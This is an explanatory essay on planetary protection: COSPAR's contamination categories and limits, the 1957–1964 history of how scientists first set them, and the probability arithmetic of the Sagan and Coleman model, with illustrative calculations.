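# Planetary protection: contamination rules for space missions written before any known harm

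## What planetary protection is and how its rules work today

Planetary protection is the practice of limiting the biological and organic contamination that space missions could spread between Earth and other bodies in the Solar System. Forward contamination occurs when a mission carries Earth organisms or organic material to another body, and back contamination would occur if a mission brought extraterrestrial organisms to Earth. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), a non-governmental scientific body founded in 1958, maintains the international rules. Nobody has yet found life beyond Earth or observed harm from contamination in either direction.

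Forward contamination begins where people build the spacecraft. Technicians shed microbes, and some bacteria form spores, dormant cells hardy enough to survive cleaning and possibly a flight to Mars. If a microbe arrives alive, an instrument that looks for life may detect it, and scientists may mistake it for Martian life. It may also reach somewhere warm and wet enough to multiply, and later missions would then have trouble telling what was there originally. Nonliving material matters too, because propellant residues or adhesives can leave faint traces of organic (carbon-based) molecules, which researchers look for when they study how life began.

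Back contamination can occur only if a mission returns to Earth. Contamination could arrive in the sample itself or in dust on the outside of the capsule, so COSPAR's return rules cover hardware as well as rock. Several return missions are under way or planned. Japan launched its Martian Moons eXploration spacecraft in October 2026 to bring back material from Phobos, a moon of Mars, in 2031, according to The Planetary Society's *Sudden changes and slow burns* (2026). China is preparing a Mars sample return mission, Tianwen-3, and NASA plans to convene a team in January 2027 to work out how to fetch the samples its Perseverance rover has collected, as Space.com reported in *NASA kick-starts a fresh push to bring Mars samples home* (2026).

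### The two aims and their limits

The current policy, which COSPAR (2026) published in January, has two objectives. Missions must not compromise research into chemical evolution (the build-up of complex organic molecules before life) or the origin and evolution of life. They must also protect Earth from any hazard in the extraterrestrial matter that spacecraft bring back.

The first aim is narrower than the name "planetary protection" suggests. If there are microbes on Mars, the policy shields them because scientists want to study them. COSPAR says on its Panel's web page that the policy does not protect the Moon or other bodies for their own sake. The policy also does not cover heritage sites, space debris or asteroid impacts. Asteroid impacts belong to the separate field of planetary defence.

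The protection also lasts for a limited time, which COSPAR calls the period of biological exploration, during which a body should stay clean enough for scientists to search it for life. For Mars, the period is 50 years from a spacecraft's launch. For icy worlds, which are large ice-covered bodies such as Jupiter's moon Europa, it is 1,000 years from the beginning of this century. COSPAR attributes the difference to how often it expects missions to go, since a body with fewer missions takes longer to explore adequately.

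### Who does what

COSPAR offers the policy to spacefaring nations as a voluntary standard. Its Panel on Planetary Protection reviews the science and drafts changes, which COSPAR's Bureau must approve before they take effect. Space agencies such as NASA and the European Space Agency turn the policy into engineering requirements and choose how to meet them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their agencies and companies do in space and requires them to authorize and supervise private missions.

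About half the Panel's members represent national or international authorities, mostly space agencies, and the other half are independent scientists. COSPAR bars the chair and vice-chairs from representing any such authority, but agencies still help write the limits they will have to meet.

### From category to duties

Every mission receives a category based on its destination and what it will do there. The rules for a Mars orbiter are less strict than those for a Mars lander, and the rules for a Moon lander are less strict than either. The table lists the categories in the January 2026 policy.

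| Category | Example body | Mission type | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Io, a moon of Jupiter | Flyby, orbiter or lander | No limits on microbes or organic material; little or no documentation |
| II | The Moon | Flyby, orbiter or lander | A short plan and brief reports; for lunar landers, an inventory of organic material |
| III | Mars | Flyby or orbiter | Fuller documentation, cleanroom assembly, a limit on the chance of impact, microbial reduction if necessary |
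| IV | Mars | Probe or lander | Category III measures plus microbe counts, a limit on living microbes and active steps to reduce them |
| V, unrestricted Earth return | The Moon | Sample return | Duties on the outbound flight only |
| V, restricted Earth return | Mars | Sample return | No destructive impact on return; containment of unsterilized samples and hardware; testing or sterilization before release |

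Category V applies in addition to the outbound category, so a mission that lands on Mars and brings rock back to Earth must meet the Category IV requirements on the way out and the restricted Earth return requirements on the way back.

For outbound missions, the largest practical difference is between Category II and Categories III and IV, and the choice depends on how likely contamination is to compromise later research. Category II applies where scientists see only a "remote" chance, which COSPAR defines as meaning that the body has no environment where Earth organisms could survive and replicate, or that spacecraft microbes are very unlikely to reach one. Categories III and IV apply where the chance is "significant", meaning that such environments exist and some plausible mechanism could carry contamination to them. For icy worlds, COSPAR applies the stricter categories by default, and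 a mission team that wants Category II must support its case with a calculation.

Once a mission has its category, engineers can meet its requirements in several ways. The cheapest is to keep unsterilized hardware from hitting the target. A rocket's upper stage isn't sterilized and follows roughly the same path as the spacecraft it releases, so navigators aim slightly away from the target and let the spacecraft correct its course later. Engineers call this trajectory biasing. COSPAR's guideline is that any part of a launch vehicle should have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting Mars over 50 years.

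The rules are more flexible for orbiters. A Mars orbiter's team can show that the chance of impact is at most 1 in 100 for the first 20 years after launch and at most 5 in 100 for the following 30. If the team cannot show this, it can clean the orbiter to the lander standard, on the reasoning that a crash would then do no more harm than a landing.

The main tool for landers is a limit on bioburden, the estimated number of living microbes on or in the spacecraft. A basic Mars lander may carry up to 500,000 spores in total. Limits are tighter for landers that search for living organisms or enter a Special Region, a part of Mars where Earth organisms might multiply. Technicians assemble the hardware in cleanrooms, wipe surfaces with alcohol, and culture samples to see what grows. They can also bake parts that tolerate heat. For the European rover Rosalind Franklin, engineers applied dry heat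 at 125°C for 35 hours and 26 minutes (Coustenis, Hedman and colleagues, 2023, *Planetary protection*).

A mission can show compliance either by counting microbes or by calculating the probability that it will contaminate its target. In slides for a COSPAR meeting in January, NASA (2026) described how its engineers calculate this probability. They define what would count as success, draw a tree of the events that could lead to contamination, model each pivotal event and then check the result. For an orbiter near an icy moon, the events include microbes surviving the cruise, the spacecraft striking the surface, and living cells reaching somewhere warm enough to grow. COSPAR's guideline is a contamination probability of no more than 1 in 1,000 over the period of biological exploration, unless it gives a more specific figure.

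Laboratories can repeat a spore count, but it measures cleanliness, which is only indirectly related to harm. A calculated probability of contamination relates more directly to harm, but it depends on estimates, such as how long a cell survives in Martian soil, that nobody can check against a known case of contamination.

### Rules written without an accident

Most safety standards follow accidents. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, governments negotiated the first international convention on safety at sea, which they signed in 1914. Rule-makers can learn from such a disaster what went wrong and roughly how much harm it did. They can later judge their rules by whether fewer ships sink, or whether fewer people drown when ships do sink.

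Planetary protection is a set of safety rules adopted before anyone has observed the harm they are meant to prevent. The biologists Joshua Lederberg and Dean Cowie explained the reason in 1958, writing that scientists were in the "awkward situation of being able to spoil certain possibilities for scientific investigations" well before they could carry those investigations out (quoted in Coustenis and colleagues). A rocket can deliver microbes to a planet many years before anyone can send a laboratory to look for native ones.

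Waiting for evidence was also a poor option because nobody knows how to clean a contaminated planet, and the damage could easily go unnoticed. No one would see bacteria growing beside an old lander unless a later mission looked for them.

The rule writers have no accident record to work from, so they set a limit on something they can measure, such as spores on a metal surface, as a proxy for something they can't, such as the loss of a future discovery. COSPAR, which writes the rules, considers the probability that Earth microbes will proliferate on another body "extremely low" because most known surfaces appear hostile to life, but it allows that there may be pockets where they could grow.

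More than six decades without observed harm do not show whether the contamination limits are right, because the record would look the same if the rules had never been needed. The origin of the limits is also open to argument. In a directive that Cowing (2026) posted in September as *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*, Jared Isaacman asserted that COSPAR's original limit of 1 in 10,000 reflected what heat sterilization could then achieve. If he is right, the limit was not an estimate of tolerable harm. But he was arguing for replacing the present procedures, so his account needs to be checked against documents from the 1960s.

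### Why the direction of travel matters

Forward contamination mainly threatens knowledge. The worst plausible result is that scientists get a wrong answer about life on another world, or permanently lose the chance to learn the right one. That could be a very large loss, because the question is among the biggest in science and the evidence may exist in only a few places. But it would injure nobody, and it is reasonable to weigh it against the cost of cleaning spacecraft and the discoveries that cheaper or more frequent missions might allow.

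Back contamination could threaten people and ecosystems. An organism from Mars might well be unable to grow on Earth. If it could, the damage would have no obvious upper limit, and most of the people harmed would have had no part in the decision to fly. Coustenis and colleagues connect this half of the policy with the precautionary principle of environmental protection, roughly the idea that uncertainty about a grave harm doesn't justify doing nothing about it. COSPAR's principles for crewed missions to Mars rank safeguarding Earth as the highest planetary protection priority.

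COSPAR's rules are much stricter for restricted Earth return than for outbound flights. On the outbound flight, COSPAR tolerates a stated chance of failure, such as 1 in 100 for a Mars orbiter. For restricted Earth return, it absolutely prohibits destructive impact. If the container appears to have failed and the team cannot sterilize the sample, the team should abandon the sample and keep the spacecraft away from Earth and the Moon. No engineer can build a capsule with zero risk, so agencies still have to decide how small a risk is acceptable. A person can consistently believe that the limits for Mars landers are too strict and that the plans for handling Martian rock on Earth are too loose.

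Contamination carried to Mars can also complicate the return of samples to Earth. If an Earth microbe traveled to Mars on a drill and came back inside a sample, laboratory staff who detected it might be unable to rule out a Martian origin. They would then have to keep the whole sample locked away, and later missions could face stricter rules. To avoid such false alarms, COSPAR normally asks missions that collect samples on the surface of Mars to meet the outbound cleanliness standard for missions that search for life there.

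### Turning points, 1957 to 2026

- 1957: The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite.
- 1958: The International Council of Scientific Unions adopts a code of conduct on contamination and founds COSPAR.
- 1961: NASA's Ranger probes become the first missions to use the code.
- 1964: COSPAR adopts quantitative limits for Mars.
- 1967: The Outer Space Treaty enters into force, with a duty in Article IX to avoid "harmful contamination", a phrase it does not define.
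- 1969: NASA quarantines the crew of Apollo 11 after their return from the Moon.
- 1976: Two Viking landers, which NASA had sterilized with heat before launch, reach Mars.
- 1984: COSPAR moves to categories based on target and mission type.
- 1994: COSPAR separates Mars landers that search for life from those that do not.
- 2002: COSPAR consolidates its policy and adds rules for Special Regions on Mars.
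- 2008: COSPAR moves the Moon from Category I to Category II.
- 2020: NASA (2020) issues interim directives on the Moon and on human missions to Mars; SpaceNews reports that the first places most of the Moon in Category I under NASA's own rules.
- 2021: COSPAR keeps the Moon in Category II but reduces the reporting duties for landings away from the poles and permanently shadowed regions.
- 2024: COSPAR restructures its policy for the first time, according to NASA's *Restructured COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy Recently Released* (2024).
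- January 2026: COSPAR publishes the present policy, with new rules for icy worlds.
- September 2026: Isaacman orders NASA back to a probability limit as its baseline. COSPAR's Panel endorses an optional probability route for Mars, with a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per mission, and prepares to submit it to the Bureau for final approval, according to a statement that Cowing (2026), in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*, reposted.

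## How scientists set the first contamination limits, 1957 to 1964

Scientists worried about contaminating the Moon before they worried about Mars. In late 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg had dinner in Calcutta with the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Haldane mused that the Soviets might mark the fortieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution that November by setting off a thermonuclear bomb on the Moon. According to NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), a history of planetary protection, Lederberg dated his interest in space to this conversation, which convinced him that military and propaganda competition could push scientific interests aside altogether.

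Lederberg warned in *Cosmic Microbiology*, an undated memo written at the University of Wisconsin, that rockets might spoil the Moon before anyone could study it. Astronomers supposed that the airless Moon had collected cosmic dust for ages, and Lederberg hoped to use the dust to test panspermia, the hypothesis that living spores drift through space and seed planets. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had proposed that one spore was enough to seed a planet, so a fair test would have to detect very small numbers of spores. Lederberg estimated the Moon's surface at about 40 trillion square metres and noted that a kilogram of contaminated material could hold 10 trillion bacteria, enough to leave about one on every four square metres if spread evenly.

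The International Astronautical Federation discussed lunar and planetary contamination at its 1956 congress in Rome, a year before any satellite flew. Lederberg later wrote in a newspaper column that, as far as he knew, serious scientific discussion of the subject began with a paper he and Dean Cowie published in 1958. Although he was not the first to raise it, he had the attention of the US National Academy of Sciences, which had the standing to raise the matter internationally.

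### The Academy's resolution and CETEX

On 8 February 1958 the Council of the National Academy of Sciences urged scientists to plan their first lunar and planetary missions so that they would not "compromise and make impossible forever after critical scientific experiments". The *Addendum to Minutes of the Meeting of the Council* (1958) records this appeal and the Academy's promise to try to prevent contamination in any experiments it joined. The Council also asked the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a federation of scientific bodies, to assess the danger and help develop ways to prevent it. Lederberg recalled that the Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, left the issue with ICSU so that it would not become an American proposal that somebody had to persuade the rest of the world to accept.

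ICSU responded by setting up the Committee on Contamination by Extraterrestrial Exploration (CETEX) in March 1958, according to COSPAR's later account to the United Nations. The Belgian biochemist Marcel Florkin presided and expected delegates from seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union.

CETEX met in The Hague on 12 and 13 May, and its rapporteur, Alexander (1958), sent Lederberg the draft findings on biological contamination two days later. The committee saw no possibility that Earth microbes would grow on the Moon, because no known cell multiplies without water. It worried that large molecules from Earth might act as templates and disturb any "pre-life" chemistry in the dust. A dead bacterium could do this as well as a live one, so sterilizing the rocket would not help. CETEX therefore recommended confining landings to limited areas.

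CETEX was stricter about Mars. It believed that Mars had water, nitrogen, carbon oxides and light, so some Earth organisms had a reasonable chance of growing there. It therefore concluded that no spacecraft should land on Mars, deliberately or by accident, until its builders had taken every precaution to exclude living organisms. It thought the same might apply to Venus.

The committee also considered non-biological damage. It estimated the Moon's atmosphere at only 10 to 100 tons, so the exhaust from one landing could alter it. A nuclear explosion might help seismologists study the Moon's interior but spoil the surface for chemists by scattering radioactive material. CETEX concluded that researchers needed a code of conduct to settle such conflicts, but thought it had too little data to write a specific one.

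### "Moondust" and the move to COSPAR

While CETEX was finishing its draft, Lederberg and Cowie (1958) presented their paper *Moondust* in Washington, and *Science* published it on 27 June. They argued that lunar dust might preserve a record of how organic molecules formed before life existed, much as fossils record later evolution. They agreed that radiation made panspermia hard to defend but considered the hypothesis too important to reject without a test. They also observed that people were about to provide the mechanism panspermia lacked, since a rocket could carry microbes safely from Earth to another world.

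One of their arguments favored very strict limits. They wrote that contamination matters only relative to what instruments can detect, and that instruments improve. A trace that was undetectable in 1958 might confuse chemists decades later. This is a sound reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how clean a spacecraft must be.

ICSU founded COSPAR in Washington in early October 1958. Time reported that scientists at the meeting pleaded with the United States and the Soviet Union to be careful, just as the Americans were preparing to send a rocket around the Moon and the Soviets seemed tempted to hit the Moon with one. COSPAR nearly lost its Soviet members at the start because they objected to the high proportion of Western representatives and wanted separate memberships for Ukraine and Byelorussia. Under the compromise, any nation with some space activity could join, and the Soviet Union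 and the United States each received a vice-presidency.

CETEX met once more, in March 1959, and then handed its work to COSPAR. In its second report, CETEX repeated the warning about Mars but said sterilization would be needed only until crewed ships could study the planet. It also suggested that builders need not sterilize the outside of a spacecraft, because sunlight would kill the microbes there during the flight.

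### WESTEX and the case for acting early

Lederberg thought CETEX had not gone far enough. In February 1959 he brought together a group of mostly Californian scientists at Stanford, where he now worked, and nicknamed it WESTEX. The chemist Melvin Calvin and the geneticist Norman Horowitz attended, and the young astronomer Carl Sagan soon joined. In a letter from Stanford University (1959), Lederberg reported that the group would regard putting even one living microbe on Mars or Venus as "a scientific catastrophe" until more was known about whether Earth life could grow there. Members were less emphatic about the Moon. Lederberg's impression was that they thought they might have to give up protecting it in exchange for protecting the planets.

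The group found a physical flaw in CETEX's plan to confine lunar contamination to a few landing areas. Anything that falls onto the Moon arrives at escape velocity or faster. A fragment that keeps half its energy after impact still moves fast enough to orbit, and with no air to slow it, it could come down anywhere. Many astronomers thought the bright rays around the crater Tycho, which run for thousands of kilometres, were debris from a meteorite impact. Heat from a crash might sterilize the wreckage, but the pieces that flew farthest would probably heat up least.

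WESTEX (1959) also doubted that sunlight would clean the outside of a spacecraft. The American probe Pioneer IV had flown with the lower part of its payload in permanent shadow.

The main reason for acting before anyone had seen harm was that contamination could be irreversible. Lederberg contrasted biology with physics, where a botched experiment leads at most to "exasperation, delay and waste". A misplaced microbe could multiply, and nobody could recall it. He argued that scientists therefore had to err on the side of caution.

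The knowledge at risk also had no obvious substitute, because biologists had only one example of life to study, and all of it appeared to share the same basic chemistry. Lederberg wrote that the unspoiled surfaces of other planets might be the only way humans would ever have to test their ideas about how life begins. Lederberg and Cowie had shown that such a test would be delicate even without contamination. If Martian organisms contained DNA, biologists would struggle to tell whether life on the two planets shared an ancestor or had developed DNA separately. Even a few bacteria carried from Florida on a spacecraft would make that question much harder to answer.

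Finally, the founders believed that precautions would be cheap. WESTEX expected strict decontamination to add an "immeasurably small fraction" to the cost of a mission. In July 1959 Lederberg chaired a small meeting at Stanford on how to carry it out, with participants from NASA, its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, General Electric and the Army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick. The Space Science Board's *Minutes Ad Hoc Group on Space Probe Sterilization* (1959) record that the group concluded sterilization should be feasible and "relatively simple". Workers would scrub the parts, which removes about 99% of bacteria, then fumigate the whole probe with ethylene oxide, a gas that penetrates rubber and most plastics.

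The founders were right that the harm could be permanent, but their estimate of the cost of preventing it had very little basis and was the weakest part of their case. The same minutes record that the group had no information on how many microbes a finished payload carried, and that the gas could not enter sealed components. Army biologists later found live microbes inside capacitors and resistors fresh from the manufacturer.

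### The doubts, and NASA's first instructions

NASA's own engineers and physicists saw the difficulty at once. At the Goddard Space Flight Center, Leslie Meredith asked how clean a probe had to be when the planet was so much larger, and why anyone should clean the rest of the probe if the insides of its transistors stayed dirty. His colleague John Townsend did not think scientists knew enough to say whether a danger existed. He added that Goddard had too few biologists, no suitable cleanrooms and no assembly staff who knew hospital methods, and that technicians kept opening payloads for tests until the last minutes before launch.

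The Space Science Board, the Academy's advisory body on space, endorsed the Stanford group's recommendations in September 1959, and NASA's Administrator, Keith Glennan, promised in October to do his best to follow them. That month Abe Silverstein, who directed the agency's space flight programmes, ordered its centres by letter to sterilize any payload that might hit a celestial body. According to NASA's history, his letters were the agency's first official directives on the subject. In one of them, he told Goddard to sterilize a lunar magnetometer probe and named ethylene oxide as the most feasible agent.

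Scientists also objected that some worlds would kill whatever a spacecraft brought, an argument that was strongest for the Moon. A National Academies monograph from the early 1960s described an impact that scattered about 0.4 microbes per square metre across the lunar surface. Ultraviolet light would kill the exposed ones within hours and leave fewer than 0.01 alive per square metre, too few for existing methods to detect. WESTEX had already answered this kind of argument by noting that the Moon's surface is uneven, so some spores would land in shade.

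Mars was harder to dismiss in this way because of what CETEX believed about its water and air. The astronomer William Sinton had also shown WESTEX infrared measurements that might indicate complex organic molecules there, though the group noted that the signals were weak. When others claimed that a planet was too hostile for life, Lederberg replied that average conditions do not rule out local exceptions, even on Venus, which was thought to be hot. This argument put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to skip sterilization.

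Horowitz, a member of WESTEX, gave some support to sterilizing outbound spacecraft but thought his colleagues exaggerated the danger of bringing material back to Earth. He argued that a disaster would require microbes to exist on the planet, be dangerous to humans and defeat every attempt to control them. He considered each of these improbable and the chance of all three tiny. He said he would accept the risk of an early sample return if the alternative was not seeing Martian soil in his lifetime. Even assuming that Columbus's voyages had brought syphilis to Europe, he defended them because he thought the gains outweighed the disease.

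Lederberg replied that modern methods let explorers have both the benefits and the safety. Aaron Novick, a biophysicist in the group, answered more angrily. He pointed out that the myxoma virus had at first killed 99% of Australia's rabbits, and that Columbus's crew might have brought home something as deadly. Novick's argument was stronger, because Horowitz's multiplication gave the chance of a disaster but left out how bad it would be.

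### Why action was possible so early

Only a few people did this work, according to the records. Florkin presided over CETEX and then sat on the panel that drafted the 1964 limits. Sagan served on WESTEX and then as that panel's rapporteur. Lederberg led WESTEX, belonged to the Space Science Board and chaired its meeting on sterilization. They could work through ICSU, which already connected scientists on both sides of the Cold War, so they did not have to wait for governments to create a new organization.

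Biologists also had a professional interest in the outcome. According to NASA's history, Lederberg used the fear of contamination to argue for funding the search for extraterrestrial life. His Stanford laboratory later received more than $500,000 in grants. This interest does not make the fear insincere, but it helps explain why biologists pressed the issue so hard in a programme that physicists and engineers dominated.

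Industry's role is less certain. General Electric took part in the 1959 meeting, and Lockheed announced that it had scientists looking for ways to stop alien microbes from reaching Earth, as Time's *Danger from Space?* reported. No company was selling trips to the planets, so none had that business to defend, which probably made agreement easier. The opposition that did arise came from government staff with launches to prepare.

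Rivalry may have helped as well, because each power had reason to look responsible and to portray the other as reckless. Two episodes are consistent with this. In March 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that countries should discuss in advance any experiment that might hinder others' exploration. In May 1963 the Soviet delegate Anatoli Blagonravov complained at the United Nations about West Ford, an American experiment that had put large numbers of tiny copper needles into orbit. But neither episode shows that either government sterilized a spacecraft because it wanted to look responsible. Rivalry also hindered the effort, because the Soviets disclosed so little about their designs that foreign scientists could not judge how clean their spacecraft were.

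### The limits of 1964

In 1962 COSPAR created a Consultative Group on Potentially Harmful Effects of Space Experiments under the Indian physicist Vikram Sarabhai. Its members accepted that nobody could guarantee a sterile spacecraft at a bearable cost, so they had to decide what chance of contamination to tolerate. In February 1964, while specialists worked on an answer, the group urged the launching nations to send only flybys to Mars for the time being.

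The specialists, including Florkin, Sagan, a NASA official and the Soviet microbiologist A. A. Imshenetskii, met in Florence that May. They proposed two limits in their report, which appeared in COSPAR's *Contamination of the Moon and Planets* (1964). The chance that a planetary lander carried even one living organism should be below 1 in 10,000. The chance that an unsterilized flyby or orbiter hit the planet by accident should be below 3 in 100,000 over roughly the first decade of exploration by landers. Both are far stricter than the present limits for Mars missions.

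To show why a single organism mattered, the panel imagined one that divided every 30 days. If none of its descendants died, they would be about as numerous as all the bacteria on Earth within eight years. The panel called this a simple illustration. No real population grows that way for long.

The panel called the scientific case for sterility "absolute" but based the degree of sterility on the risk it would accept to keep exploration from becoming "impossibly difficult". It also judged that engineers could meet the limits "by known means". This partly supports Isaacman's claim that heat sterilization set the original limit, since feasibility did influence the choice. But the panel said it calculated the figure from acceptable risk and did not mention heat as the basis.

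The Consultative Group went further than the panel and proposed asking the United Nations to declare Mars a "Temporary Biological Preserve", where biological research would take priority over everything else. COSPAR's Executive Council adopted its resolution on 20 May 1964, and the United Nations (1964) annexed the text to that year's report on outer space. Silverstein had told NASA's engineers to sterilize their payloads in 1959, and COSPAR now gave them a numerical target of 1 in 10,000.

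## The arithmetic behind the limits, 1964 to 1969

COSPAR adopted the Florence panel's limits in Resolution 26, although the scientists who chose them had no data on the harm contamination might cause. According to the text quoted in the National Academies' *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), the limit on the chance of an accidental impact stayed at 3 in 100,000, and the limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of a living organism being aboard now applied to craft entering a planet's atmosphere as well as to landers.

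The panel dealt with this by leaving the size of the harm out of the calculation. Its members decided how sure they wanted to be that scientists could finish exploring Mars before anyone contaminated it. They then estimated how many missions the exploration would take and divided the acceptable risk among them. COSPAR's report of the meeting calls this a "waiting time problem", a question about how long a chance event, in this case contamination, takes to happen.

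### The Sagan and Coleman model

Carl Sagan, the panel's rapporteur, worked out the method with the physicist Sidney Coleman. They published it in May 1965 in a journal whose editors noted that the article had been the basis for the discussion in Florence. *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, which grew out of its author's comments to a NASA subcommittee that December, restates the model and its numbers.

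Sagan and Coleman wanted a 99.9% chance of completing 1,200 successful experiments before contamination. They first calculated how many landings this would take. They assumed that each lander would carry about 20 experiments and have a 9 in 10 chance of functioning after landing. They gave each experiment roughly a 1 in 10 chance of both working as designed and being suited to conditions on Mars. That comes to 20 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 1.8 successful experiments per landing, so 1,200 successes would take about 667 landings.

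Every landing adds some risk. Suppose a lander releases an average of σ living organisms onto the surface, where σ is far below one, and each organism has a probability Pm of surviving, growing and spreading. The landing then has about a σ × Pm chance of contaminating the planet. When such risks are small, the total over many missions is close to their sum. For m landings, and n flybys or orbiters that each have a probability Pi of crashing, the condition is:

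(m × σ × Pm) + (n × Pi) = ln(1/0.999) ≈ 0.001

The second term has no growth factor, so the model treats any crash by an unsterilized spacecraft as certain contamination.

Sagan and Coleman divided the 0.001 equally between the two terms. The landers' half, 0.0005, allows each of 667 landings a contamination risk of about 7.5 in 10 million. They took Pm to be 1 in 100, so σ could be a hundred times that risk, or about 7.5 in 100,000. They assumed 30 flybys and orbiters for the other half, which allows each one a chance of impact of about 1.7 in 100,000.

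They published looser figures of 2 in 10,000 for landers and 4 in 100,000 for flybys and orbiters. The *Critique* attributes most of the difference to the use of logarithms to the wrong base. This mistake did not pass directly into the international limits, because the Florence panel put its own values into the formula. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg recalled in *Contamination of Mars* (1967) that each member present gave a best estimate for every parameter, and that the group discussed the results until it settled on 1 in 10,000. The Soviet member, A. A. Imshenetskii, was absent because of illness, so no Soviet scientist contributed an estimate.

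The panel also changed COSPAR's limit to cover organisms aboard the spacecraft, whereas Sagan and Coleman's σ counted organisms released onto the surface. The two numbers are equal only if every organism aboard eventually gets out. The panel knew little about how a dead spacecraft would break up over decades of wind and temperature swings, and its wording allowed for that worst case.

### Hundreds of landings in a decade

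The model's weakest assumption about spaceflight was the number of missions. If 9 in 10 launches led to a successful landing, 667 landings would take about 740 launches. COSPAR expected the initial period of lander exploration to last roughly a decade, so space agencies would have had to launch more than one Mars lander a week. P. M. Sprey of the aircraft company Grumman had made similar calculations.

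The assumption also clashed with the figure of 30 flybys and orbiters. Every lander needs a carrier craft to bring it to Mars, and the carrier could crash too, so the two numbers should have been roughly equal. The *Critique* used the same model to recalculate the limits for 30 landers and 30 unsterilized craft, keeping the overall risk the same. The permitted chance of an organism aboard a lander rose to about 1.7 in 1,000, 17 times COSPAR's limit. The permitted chance of accidental impact by an unsterilized craft fell to 1.7 in 100,000, slightly stricter than COSPAR's limit.

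The *Critique* did not recommend changing the standards on this ground alone. Experience could correct the mission count, but not the 99.9% target, which Sagan and his co-authors described as a measure of "our commitment" to finishing the experiments. They allowed that this commitment might be uncertain by a factor of 100, and the formula gave them no basis for choosing between 99% and 99.99%.

Sagan and Coleman had published each assumption and invited readers to substitute their own, so an outsider could find a wrong logarithm and an impossible launch schedule within a year.

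### One ceiling, divided among nations

A limit on each mission does not limit the total risk, which grows with every launch. In May 1966 a COSPAR subcommittee recommended that the chance of contaminating a planet of biological interest not exceed 1 in 1,000 during the whole period of biological exploration. Sagan and Coleman had accepted the same risk, and the subcommittee proposed making it the rule itself. The National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) describes the 1964 limits as an interim framework, which COSPAR replaced in 1967 with limits for the whole period of exploration. On 6 September 1967, NASA issued its own directive with the 1 in 1,000 ceiling.

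A longer period leaves room for more missions, so each must take a smaller share of the risk. The 1964 panel assumed a period of about ten years. COSPAR's 2026 policy uses 50 years from launch, citing a 1969 COSPAR document and the National Academies' 2006 study.

COSPAR then divided the ceiling among the countries that launched spacecraft. According to NASA's history of planetary protection, the United States and the Soviet Union each received 4.4 in 10,000, and all other nations together received 1.2 in 10,000, for a total of 1 in 1,000. The equal shares for the two powers seem to reflect diplomacy more than a forecast of what each would launch.

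In the United States, NASA's planetary quarantine officer divided the national share again, giving each mission an allowance based on its type and on how many similar missions NASA expected to fly. A consulting firm, Exotech Systems, kept a running estimate of the chance that past missions had already contaminated each planet, and the allowances could change as that estimate did. The two Viking missions began with allowances of 7.2 in 100,000 each. After earlier Mariner flights to Mars had gone well, the officer raised the Viking missions' combined allowance to 2 in 10,000.

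A shared budget works only if every country stays within its part, and Soviet secrecy made that impossible to check. In 1967 Bruce Murray and two colleagues argued in *Science* that a Soviet probe might already have carried microbes to Mars. They concluded that the United States could relax its standards and aim to deliver no more than some fraction of the microbes the Soviets had probably delivered.

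Sagan and colleagues replied that possible past contamination reduces the value of precautions only in proportion to its probability. If there were a 10% chance that Mars was already contaminated, keeping it clean would still be worth about 90% as much as before. They compared Murray's proposal to throwing matches into a dry forest because the person in front had thrown one. The reply is convincing on American policy, but it doesn't solve the quota system's problem. If the Soviets had used more than their share of the allowed risk, the total could exceed 1 in 1,000 however careful the Americans were.

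### The calculation for one mission

To compare a mission with its allowance, engineers need an estimate of its own risk. They usually multiply a starting number of microbes by the chance of passing each step between the launch pad and growth on another world:

Probability of contamination ≈ initial microbes × survival in flight × chance of impact × release × growth

The table applies the formula to an imaginary Mars orbiter that nobody has sterilized. All the values are illustrative.

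| Factor | Meaning | Illustrative value | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial microbes | Living microbes on or in the spacecraft at launch | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Survival in flight | Fraction that survive vacuum, radiation and heating on the way | 1 in 10 | 10,000 |
| Chance of impact | Chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface; 1 for a successful lander | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Release | Chance that a surviving microbe gets out of the hardware | 1 in 10 | 10 |
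| Growth | Chance that a released microbe survives on Mars and multiplies | 1 in 1 million | 0.00001 |

Strictly, the result is the average number of microbes that would start growing, but when it is far below one, it is close to the probability that any will. The imaginary orbiter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contaminating Mars, so it would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000.

Suppose only the growth factor changes. If it is 1 in 10,000, the orbiter's risk rises to 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. If it is 1 in 100 million, the risk falls to 1 in 10 million, and cleaning the spacecraft may seem unnecessary. To offset the highest growth value, engineers would have to remove 99% of the microbes or cut the chance of impact from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

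Experts in the 1960s disagreed by at least this much. In 1962 L. D. Jaffe of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimated from tests under simulated Martian conditions that a microbe released on Mars was almost certain to grow. Two or three years later, Sagan and Coleman assumed a 1 in 100 chance of growth. In 1967 Norman Horowitz, the geneticist who had argued with Lederberg over sample return, concluded with two colleagues that the chance was negligible and that cleaning the outside of a lander should be enough.

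Jaffe thought a microbe had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding suitable conditions on Venus. He divided his target of 1 in 10,000 by that figure and concluded that a mission could run a 1 in 10 risk of releasing living organisms into the planet's upper atmosphere. The Florence panel was less willing to rely on indirect evidence that the surface was too hot, and it could not rule out growth in the clouds. It applied the Martian standard to Venus, a limit a thousand times stricter than Jaffe's.

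Sagan and his co-authors thought 1 in 100 might even be too low for Mars, because mission planners would seek out the warm, wet places where microbes from Earth were most likely to grow. Like Lederberg before them, they kept the burden of proof on anyone who wanted looser standards, because the stakes were so high that even a small combined risk mattered. Their point about landing sites is a good one, since the growth factor depends partly on what explorers choose to do. But the burden-of-proof rule is only a way to decide when the risk is unknown, and it doesn't improve the estimate. The Space Science Board kept revising its growth figures as data on the planets came in.

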